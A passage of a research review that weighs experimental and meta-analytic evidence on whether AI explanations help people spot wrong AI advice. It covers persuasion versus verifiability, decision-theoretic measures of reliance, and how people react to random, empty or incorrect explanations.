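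None of the explanations raised accuracy significantly on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighting was added. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. The averages don't show these opposite changes. The evidence about wrong advice is thin because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews and seven in the 20 LSAT questions.

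The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighted words were five points more accurate than those who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were easier to see in this task, since most people working alone got those reviews right. After each review, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could find out early that the AI made obvious mistakes. About 30% of participants on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer task and 11% on the LSAT questions.

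The researchers also coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Among people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said that the highlighting helped them read faster. This fits the idea that few people examine explanations closely. It also suggests that highlighting can mislead people in another way, because a reader who skims the highlighted praise at the start of a review may never reach the complaint at the end.

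Attention was also the problem in a series of experiments on apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a simple statistical model. The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula that produced them. The formula used either two features of the apartment, its size and number of bathrooms, or eight.

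In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula became better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments about as closely as people who saw no formula. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. People who saw the formula corrected these errors less than people who didn't.

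This result counts against the hopeful view, but it doesn't fit a simple account of persuasion either. If seeing the formula had made the model seem more competent, people should have followed it more closely on the ordinary apartments too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected instead that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layouts. In their fourth experiment they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't nearly disappeared. In the third experiment, participants made an estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

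### Longer answers and conversations

Highlighted words and formulas don't much help a reader who doesn't know how to use them. Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which should make their explanations easier to judge, but also makes readers more likely to be impressed by how the explanations are written.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of explanation length with three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

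With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, and the explanations did not convey most of it to participants.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. Yet they were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones without an explanation as with a long one. Their discrimination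 was 0.57 with none and 0.54 with long explanations, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

This is good evidence that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgment. It doesn't show that length alone raised confidence, since longer explanations also contain more reasons. Probability estimates also don't show what people would do with the advice, but in the multiple-choice tasks participants then answered the questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's.

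*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used behaviour as its main outcome. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the features that mattered most to the prediction and the smallest change that would reverse it. Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chatbot. The first of these chose questions from a menu. The second had a menu that also steered them towards the features they had named as reasons for their own first decisions. The third could talk freely to an agent built on GPT-4.

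He and colleagues report how often participants were right and how often they agreed with the AI. In a yes/no task, those two figures and the AI's accuracy are enough to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice. If *A* is people's accuracy, *G* their rate of agreement with the AI, and *q* the AI's accuracy, then

$$H = \frac{A+G-(1-q)}{2q} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{G-A+(1-q)}{2(1-q)}.$$

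| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | 6 points | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 1 point | 65% |
| Chatbot with menu | 90% | 87% | 3 points | 67% |
| Chatbot steered by the user's reasons | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 64% |
| Chatbot with language model | 87% | 93% | −6 points | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people follow more right advice and more wrong advice. Rounding could shift the discrimination figures by about two points, and each person saw only about three wrong predictions, so the small differences between groups mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Accuracy did not change significantly, but people became much worse at keeping their own right answers. Their relative self-reliance (RSR) was 0.57 with advice alone. It was significantly lower with the dashboard and the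 menu-based chatbots (0.23 to 0.29) and with the language model (0.11).

People who talked to the language model took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for those who saw only the advice, so haste does not explain why they were misled more often. He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding how something works much better than one really does. This fits the finding that people who talked to the language model were worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the features that mattered most to the AI. However, the experiment did not measure the illusion, and the researchers added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan.

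Matschak and colleagues tried to trace how an explanation leads to a mistake. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. About half also saw a feature attribution for each prediction. The AI was right only half the time, because the researchers had altered some of its inputs to make it err. Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

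Participants then rated how clear the AI's reasoning seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these ratings and to the changes of answer. In this model, people who saw an explanation found the AI's reasoning clearer, and this sense of clarity was linked with being misled in three ways:

- When perceived competence and responsibility were held constant, people who found the reasoning clearer were misled *less* (a coefficient of −0.255).
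- People who found the reasoning clearer also thought the AI more competent, and people who thought it competent were misled more (+0.211 for the two steps together).
- They also held the AI more responsible, and people who did so were misled more (+0.217).

These add up to +0.173, so the harmful links outweighed the helpful one. This might explain why explanations have helped in some experiments and hurt in others, since a small change in the relative strength of these links would reverse the sign of the total.

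But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, not the sense of clarity. People who are generally trusting may rate an AI as clear and competent and also follow it more, without one causing the other. The correlation between seeing an explanation and being misled was only 0.105, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. The study also did not measure fast or slow thinking, as Matschak and colleagues acknowledge. It offers a plausible account of how explanations might influence people in both directions, but only weak evidence that these explanations misled anyone.

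### What the pooled studies measured

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies into an average. Four of them bear on explanations, but none pooled discrimination.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the share of correct yes/no decisions in 33 studies from 27 articles, all experiments in which different people worked with and without explanations. In the comparison of AI advice with and without an explanation, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, was about 11 percentage points in the loan experiment, so the same gain there would be about one extra correct decision in a hundred.

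Even that may overstate the gain from explanations. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly and reported their results in full. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

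A small gain in accuracy fits either view, since people may have followed all the advice slightly more often or spotted a few more of the AI's mistakes. Haag notes that accuracy does not measure how well trust is calibrated.

Trust ratings are even less direct evidence of whether people can tell right advice from wrong. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. This is a weak link, corresponding to about 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation supports the claim that explainability and trust go together, but it cannot show that people follow more wrong advice as a result, which is also part of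 the persuasion view.

The other two meta-analyses examined whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The same team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. There, people with AI performed on average 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two, though few of the studies had tested the AI alone.

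In the follow-up, people gained more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation. This is weak support for explanations, because the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory and say that it cannot establish cause. The gain is also measured against people with no AI at all, so it includes the benefit of the advice itself. The shortfall against the better partner is more informative, because it shows that people often had access to better answers than the ones they gave. They could have improved by getting better at telling good advice from bad, or in some cases simply by following the AI more.

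### How defenders of explanations reply

Defenders of explanations can object that many of these experiments gave people no real way to use the explanations. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer and matched the arguments in tone and length. A reader could reject a wrong answer only by finding the flaw in an argument written to be convincing. Most of the participants who read language-model explanations lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. The people pricing cars rated the task 5.8 out of 7 for difficulty, and they could not tell whether a price was right from a chart of how much each feature counted toward it.

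The book-review results support this reply, since highlighting helped when the AI's mistakes were easy to see. The circuit-board experiment, where workers could compare boards with a picture of a faultless one, also supports it.

However, the reply narrows the general claim that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, limiting it to people who can judge the explanations. People often ask an AI system because they don't know the subject, which puts them in roughly the same position as the lay participants in the experiments. The loan experiment is also hard to dismiss on these grounds. Its participants had all the information the AI had and could ask what would happen if an applicant's income were different, but they still did worse at resisting the AI's mistakes.

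Another reply is that explanations do persuade, but that this isn't always bad. The loan AI was right 70% of the time, while people who saw only its advice were right 62% of the time. They would have made better decisions by following it every time, and every kind of explanation led people to follow it more often. People are also often too reluctant to take advice, as in the pooled data of Berger and colleagues. An explanation that reduces this reluctance can prevent more mistakes than it causes.

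This is a sound argument for following a better adviser, but a weak one for using explanations to persuade people to do so. A persuasive explanation has the same effect when the system is poor, so the trust it creates is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, even when it happens to do good. People can also do better by consulting an AI than by always following it. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, but they would have been right 84% of the time if an explanation had persuaded them to follow the AI every time.

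## The view that explanations help only when they make checking easier

The factory workers could check each heat map against a picture of a faultless circuit board, while the people pricing used cars had nothing to check their charts against. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is the difference that matters, because an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets her check whether the advice is right. Explanations that don't allow this tend to make people trust the AI whether it is right or wrong, as the persuasion view predicts.

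### A maze and a forecast

Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer has to solve the maze herself, trust the answer, or ignore it. If the system also draws the route, she can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are probably very slow to find but quick to check.

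Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will be arrested again, and lists his age and earlier arrests as the main reasons. A judge can confirm both facts and still not know whether the prediction is right, because that depends partly on future events, which no explanation can show her.

Many tasks fall somewhere between the two, and even in the maze, checking the explanation can only confirm that the answer is right. If the route crosses a wall, the system's argument fails, but there may be another route, so the person still has to look for one. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis, but the patient may have cancer anyway. A wrong answer can also come with a sensible explanation, as with the photograph of the guitar.

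What an explanation must show depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the system names the one with the shortest route, drawing that route doesn't rule out a shorter one to another exit. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the best route to each exit would help, and showing arguments on both sides of an answer applies the same idea. They think faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A person could check the route just as well if a different program had drawn it afterwards.

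As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification. They then checked whether people with the AI had done better than both the people alone and the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. People achieved this in all five tasks where Fok and Weld thought the explanations allowed verification, and in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's advice and confidence also achieved it.

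The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified explanations from studies whose results were already published, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, two of the tasks gave people written reasons to help them answer long multiple-choice questions. Fok and Weld counted the reasons as verifiable only in the task where people could interact with the AI. A fairer test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

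### When a check is worth making

A person may be able to check an AI's advice and still have good reason not to. Suppose she believes that the AI is right with probability 0.8, that she would lose 10 units of value from an uncaught error, and that checking takes time and effort worth 3 units. Suppose also that a check catches every error. If she accepts the advice unchecked, she loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, which is less than the 3 she would give up by checking. It is therefore rational for her to accept the advice, even though she will sometimes be wrong. If an explanation reduces the time and effort of checking to 1 unit, checking leaves her better off by 1 unit on average.

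In general, with *p* for her belief that the AI is right, *L* for the cost of an uncaught error, *s* for the share of errors that a check catches and *k* for the cost of checking, a check pays when

$$(1-p)\,s\,L > k.$$

Checking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If an error costs 20, she should check even without the explanation. Greater trust makes checking less worthwhile, so an explanation that raises trust can discourage the checking it was meant to make easier. If it cuts the cost of checking to 1 but also convinces her that the AI has a 0.95 chance of being right, the expected gain from checking falls to 0.5, and she should accept the advice unchecked.

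Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people make roughly this calculation, mostly without noticing. The researchers suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

They tested the idea on 731 online workers in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time, about as often as people did alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, up, right, up"). When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. The mazes were easy (a grid of 10 by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

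The table gives the difference in overreliance between the two conditions named in each row. A positive number means people accepted more wrong answers in the first condition. The numbers are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, against highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Answer only, against highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
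| Answer only, against highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route, against highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written route, against highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent per maze, against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance on the hard mazes. They also raised accuracy on those mazes, whereas accuracy would have fallen if people had simply become more suspicious of all the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help more when the task is harder. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one on hard mazes.

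The comparison between the two kinds of route is more convincing. Both contained the same information, but people accepted more wrong answers when the route took more effort to follow. They also accepted wrong answers about as often with a written route as with no route. This counts against the idea that any explanation persuades people, since the written routes also looked detailed and competent.

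In a small follow-up, the display turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People evidently act on a mistake once they see it, but real systems can seldom locate their own mistakes. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to see a route. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

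Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations were close to ideal. Every wrong answer came with a visible error that anyone could recognise. A heat map over an X-ray does not show errors as clearly.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic kind of checking. Its 162 online participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the extracted answers were wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. The researchers told this model to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead.

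They report how often participants were right and how often they accepted the answers. The rates below are calculated from those figures, as for the loan experiment.

| | Seconds per judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 59% | 39 points |

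The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time, but only the paragraphs did so without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paragraphs made it easier to check an answer against the article. People who saw the explanation had no article to check it against, so they were mostly deciding whether to believe a second AI. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise named the underlying evidence as their most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. This supports giving readers sources they can open.

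Irons and colleagues also found that explanations did the most harm when the answer was a list or a summary, which takes more work to check. They note that their participants had little stake in the result, and that professional data curators might be harder to persuade.

### Sound decisions that turn out badly

The usual definition of appropriate reliance counts accepting AI advice as a failure whenever the advice turns out to be wrong, which seems odd if accepting unchecked advice can be rational. Fok and Weld call this definition outcome-graded, because nobody can apply it until the result is known. In their example, a bank receives two loan applications with identical details, and the AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this definition, the loan officer relied appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, although she had no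 way of telling them apart.

They prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy. A person relies on the AI appropriately if she follows it whenever it is more likely to be right than she is, given what she knows. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, and doing so is still appropriate in the rare case when the AI is wrong.

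Outcome-graded reliance is also a poor measure of how good the final decisions are. Suppose two people sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Avery gets 80% right alone and Blake gets 50%. Their AI is right 10% of the time, but both can tell from its explanations exactly when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves. Both then have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right and Blake gets 55%.

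This criticism is sound for single decisions, but it applies less to rates over many decisions. Someone who follows right advice much more often than wrong advice must be responding to some real difference between the two. If she follows both at similar rates, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have missed the clues or there may have been none.

To settle that, a researcher needs to know how well anyone could have done with the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to calculate it. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when her own answer differs from the AI's:

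$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer}).$$

They then use as a benchmark the score of an ideal user who sees the same case and both answers. She knows how often each adviser is right in cases that look like this one, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

Suppose a dermatologist and her AI disagree about 100 photographs of moles. Half are clear, and the AI is right on 80% of these. The other half are blurred, and the AI is right on only 30% of these. She follows the AI on 40 of the clear photographs and 30 of the blurred ones, and has no other way to tell when it is right.

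| | Advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0 | 45 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 55 |
| What she does | 70 | 57 |
| Ideal user who has to follow the AI 70 times | 70 | 67 |
| Ideal user | 50 | 75 |

She makes 18 fewer correct decisions than the ideal user. She loses eight by following the AI too often, because even an ideal user who had to follow it 70 times, as she did, would get only 67 right. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. She loses the other ten by following it on the wrong moles, which they call discrimination loss. A warning to be more sceptical could recover at most the first eight, and she would have to learn that blur matters to recover the rest.

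Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT experiment of Bansal and colleagues in this way. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. A weakness of the calculation is that every question is a unique text, so an ideal user who knew how each one had turned out would know the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusion.

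Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation is worthless to the ideal user if she already has all the information about the case. A program computes the explanation *Z* from the input *X* and the prediction *Ŷ*, and she already makes perfect use of both. If *R* is her expected score with the information in brackets, then

$$R(X, \hat{Y}, Z) = R(X, \hat{Y}).$$

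An explanation can therefore help only people who can't get all the relevant information from the case themselves. This fits the maze experiments, since a maze already contains the solution and the highlighted route only makes it easier to find.

However, Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only if they allow verification. Information can help without revealing whether an answer is right. For example, a doctor who learns that a model is generally unreliable may rely more on her own examination of the patient. In their reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, heat maps over the text raised accuracy by about ten points, although highlighted words can't prove that a review is fake.

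That result is weaker support than it looks. The AI was much more accurate than the participants, so they may have done better simply by following it more often, and even highlighting words at random raised their accuracy by seven points. Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they make checking easier is too strong if helping people includes getting them to follow a more accurate adviser. Their argument holds up better as an account of how explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

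### Observed performance as an alternative

If people can seldom check a system's advice, they may do better to test the system itself. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability, meaning insight into how a system works internally, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. In Shen's view, people need to be able to run the system on cases they choose and see how it performs.

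Shen argues that interpretability isn't necessary for trust, because people already trust many devices they don't understand. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first, then gradually stop. Shen also argues that interpretability isn't sufficient, because understanding a complex system rarely lets anyone predict everything it will do. Programmers test their code even when they can read every line, and researchers run trials of a drug even when the theory behind it is good.

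This is a strong argument about trust in a system, but a track record is less useful for judging a single decision. Fok and Weld point out that someone who relies only on past performance can never outperform the better of the two advisers, since she has no reason to switch between them. A more detailed record would help. If the dermatologist knew the separate figures for clear and blurred photographs, she could match the ideal user without any explanation.

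Even a detailed track record helps only if it includes cases like the one at hand. A company deciding whether to buy a particular rival may have no comparable cases. If an AI recommends the purchase and gives reasons, the directors can check some of them, such as a claim about the rival's debts, but they can't verify the forecast that the merger will succeed. Neither a track record nor an explanation helps them much, though finding a false statement about the debts would give them reason to look again.

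Observed performance can also mislead people when conditions change. Shen describes early medical systems whose developers tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. An explanation can sometimes reveal this risk. In Shen's own example, an analysis shows that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, so people can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations helped online workers reject the text classifier that did worse on new websites.

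Shen proposes testing the system under the new conditions. This works if suitable data are available, as they were for the test that produced the scores on those websites. But the data are often unavailable until the system is in use. Shen accepts that people must then infer how the system will behave from indirect evidence, and that interpretability can be useful because it may require far less data. However, the explanation may itself be wrong, and an interpretable model may perform worse. The case for relying on observed performance is therefore strongest where conditions are stable and similar cases are common.

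### What a person needs to know to check

Recognising an automated system's mistakes takes knowledge, and so does checking its explanations. An experienced photographer turns off a camera's automatic exposure in snow because she knows it will get the scene wrong. She needs no explanation from the camera, but a beginner wouldn't know there was anything to correct. Almost anyone can see that a route crosses a wall, but to check an AI's reading of a prostate scan, a person must know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

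Fok and Weld draw on psychological studies of how groups solve problems. A group can usually solve a mathematical puzzle if one member finds the answer. That member needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Questions of judgment, such as whether someone will repay a loan, may have no solution that anyone can demonstrate.

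If this view is right, explanations should help most when people could not easily find the answer but would recognise it. People who know too little can't check the explanation, and those who know a great deal may not need it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, offer some evidence about the more capable group. They asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test to judge whether a language model's answers to competition problems were right. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The gap is about four judgments in 152, so the working made no clear difference.

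The researchers gave the same problems to three AI models acting as judges. Showing them the working raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to answer immediately, but only from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could reason first. The working helped the weaker judges far more, though AI judges are at best a rough guide to how people with less knowledge would do.

Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to measure how well seven models' written justifications exposed the models' errors. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Adding new information to the justifications, such as notes from a stronger model that had checked the individual facts, helped, but rewriting them in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably do so. A clearer style may make a justification quicker to read, but a reader who doesn't know the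 facts still can't tell which claims are wrong.

Experts have the knowledge to check explanations, but their time is scarce. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

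## Whether people notice a wrong or empty explanation

Explanations can help people reject wrong advice only if people notice when an explanation is bad. Researchers have tested whether people notice by deliberately highlighting words at random, giving reasons with no content, describing the wrong bird and removing steps from arguments. The results depended heavily on what was wrong with the explanation.

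### Four meanings of quality

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful to the system, plausible to the reader, factually correct about the case and the subject, or complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the conclusion depends on.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, true or complete. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but displays the reason "The applicant missed three payments this year." In fact she missed one, and her savings would cover the whole loan. A loan officer may well find the explanation convincing anyway, because missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

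Some of these faults are easier to find than others. The officer could find the false number by opening the payment record. She would find the omission only if she thought to ask about savings. She could not learn from the applicant's file that the system had used the postcode.

An explanation can also be unfaithful because it contains too much. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that lists every available feature when most of them had no effect on the decision. A reader could easily mistake such a list for a thorough explanation.

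### Random highlights and empty reasons

Two experiments from 2019 tested the persuasion view's prediction that even meaningless explanations work if they look real. They got different results.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked 327 people to decide whether tweets were offensive, and 286 gave usable answers. Participants judged 15 tweets alone, then judged the same tweets again with a system's predictions. The three systems were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, the last because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Some participants saw the four words that had most influenced each prediction highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting.

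The researchers checked that the first kind of highlighting was faithful. When a system was given only the four influential words, it nearly always made the same prediction as it did from the whole tweet. With four random words, it did so about three quarters of the time.

| Accuracy of the system | Trust with influential words | Trust with random words | Trust with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
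| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than highlighting did. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they could see the systems' mistakes. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the most accurate system. Highlighting random words lowered trust more than highlighting influential ones did, but only for the system with 76% accuracy. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this system's three or four mistakes in 15 tweets made people more alert to how it worked.

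People's behaviour did not match their ratings. With the most accurate system, participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong prediction in 36% of possible cases when the influential words were highlighted, 17% when random words were highlighted and 6% when nothing was highlighted. This fits the persuasion view and suggests that random words persuade less than sensible ones. But this system made only about one mistake per participant, and Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable.

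The experiment also can't show that people detect unfaithfulness, because four random words are usually implausible as well as unfaithful. A reader who sees "the" and "today" highlighted in an insulting tweet can tell something is odd without knowing anything about the system. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept highlighting that looked meaningful but did not reflect how the system worked.

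Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested reasons with no content in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They took the idea from a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". The empty reason was less effective when the favour was larger.

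Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a mock diet app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used her details to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs.

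| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is large even for such small groups, but the difference in choices could be due to chance. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to the promise rather than to merely being given a reason.

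The two experiments are easier to reconcile if people react to visible signs that an explanation is bad. Random highlighting often marks words that plainly don't matter, whereas an empty sentence about an algorithm contains nothing a reader could recognise as wrong. Participants choosing a lunch for an imaginary mother also have little reason to look closely.

### Wrong reasons for right advice

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied this with 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds. A short test divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. They each identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Some participants received short descriptions of the bird as explanations, while others received three photographs that the system treated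 as most similar.

The researchers called an explanation right if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the AI had misidentified the bird. A wrong description contained a false statement, such as that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head. A wrong set of photographs contained at least two birds of other species. In one case the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but the three photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

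Each participant saw three birds for each combination of correct or wrong advice and correct or wrong explanation. When the explanation was correct, people more often switched from a wrong answer to correct advice (higher RAIR) but less often resisted wrong advice (lower RSR) than when it was wrong. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on their overall accuracy.

Nearly all of this reaction came from the people who saw photographs. Experts resisted wrong advice 57% of the time when the photographs were wrong, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species that the AI had wrongly named. With written descriptions, experts' resistance differed by only nine points, in the opposite direction. Non-experts switched to right advice 26 points more often with right photographs than with wrong ones, but only three points more often with right descriptions than with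 wrong ones. (Another passage of the paper gives the opposite direction for non-experts, but their accuracy figures support this one.)

The photographs may have worked because their faults were easy to see. Even someone who can't name any of the birds can see that three pictures show different kinds. In 90% of the wrong explanations of right advice, the photographs showed a mix of species, so people may have reacted to the mix and not to the mismatch with the AI's answer. To notice a false description, they had to know what the named species looks like.

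Noticing the faults helped people little because the researchers had made wrong explanations equally common with right and wrong advice, so an explanation's quality didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Some "wrong" explanations pointed to the right answer. For example, when the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, all three photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. In ordinary use, bad explanations might accompany wrong advice more often, and people would then benefit from reacting to them.

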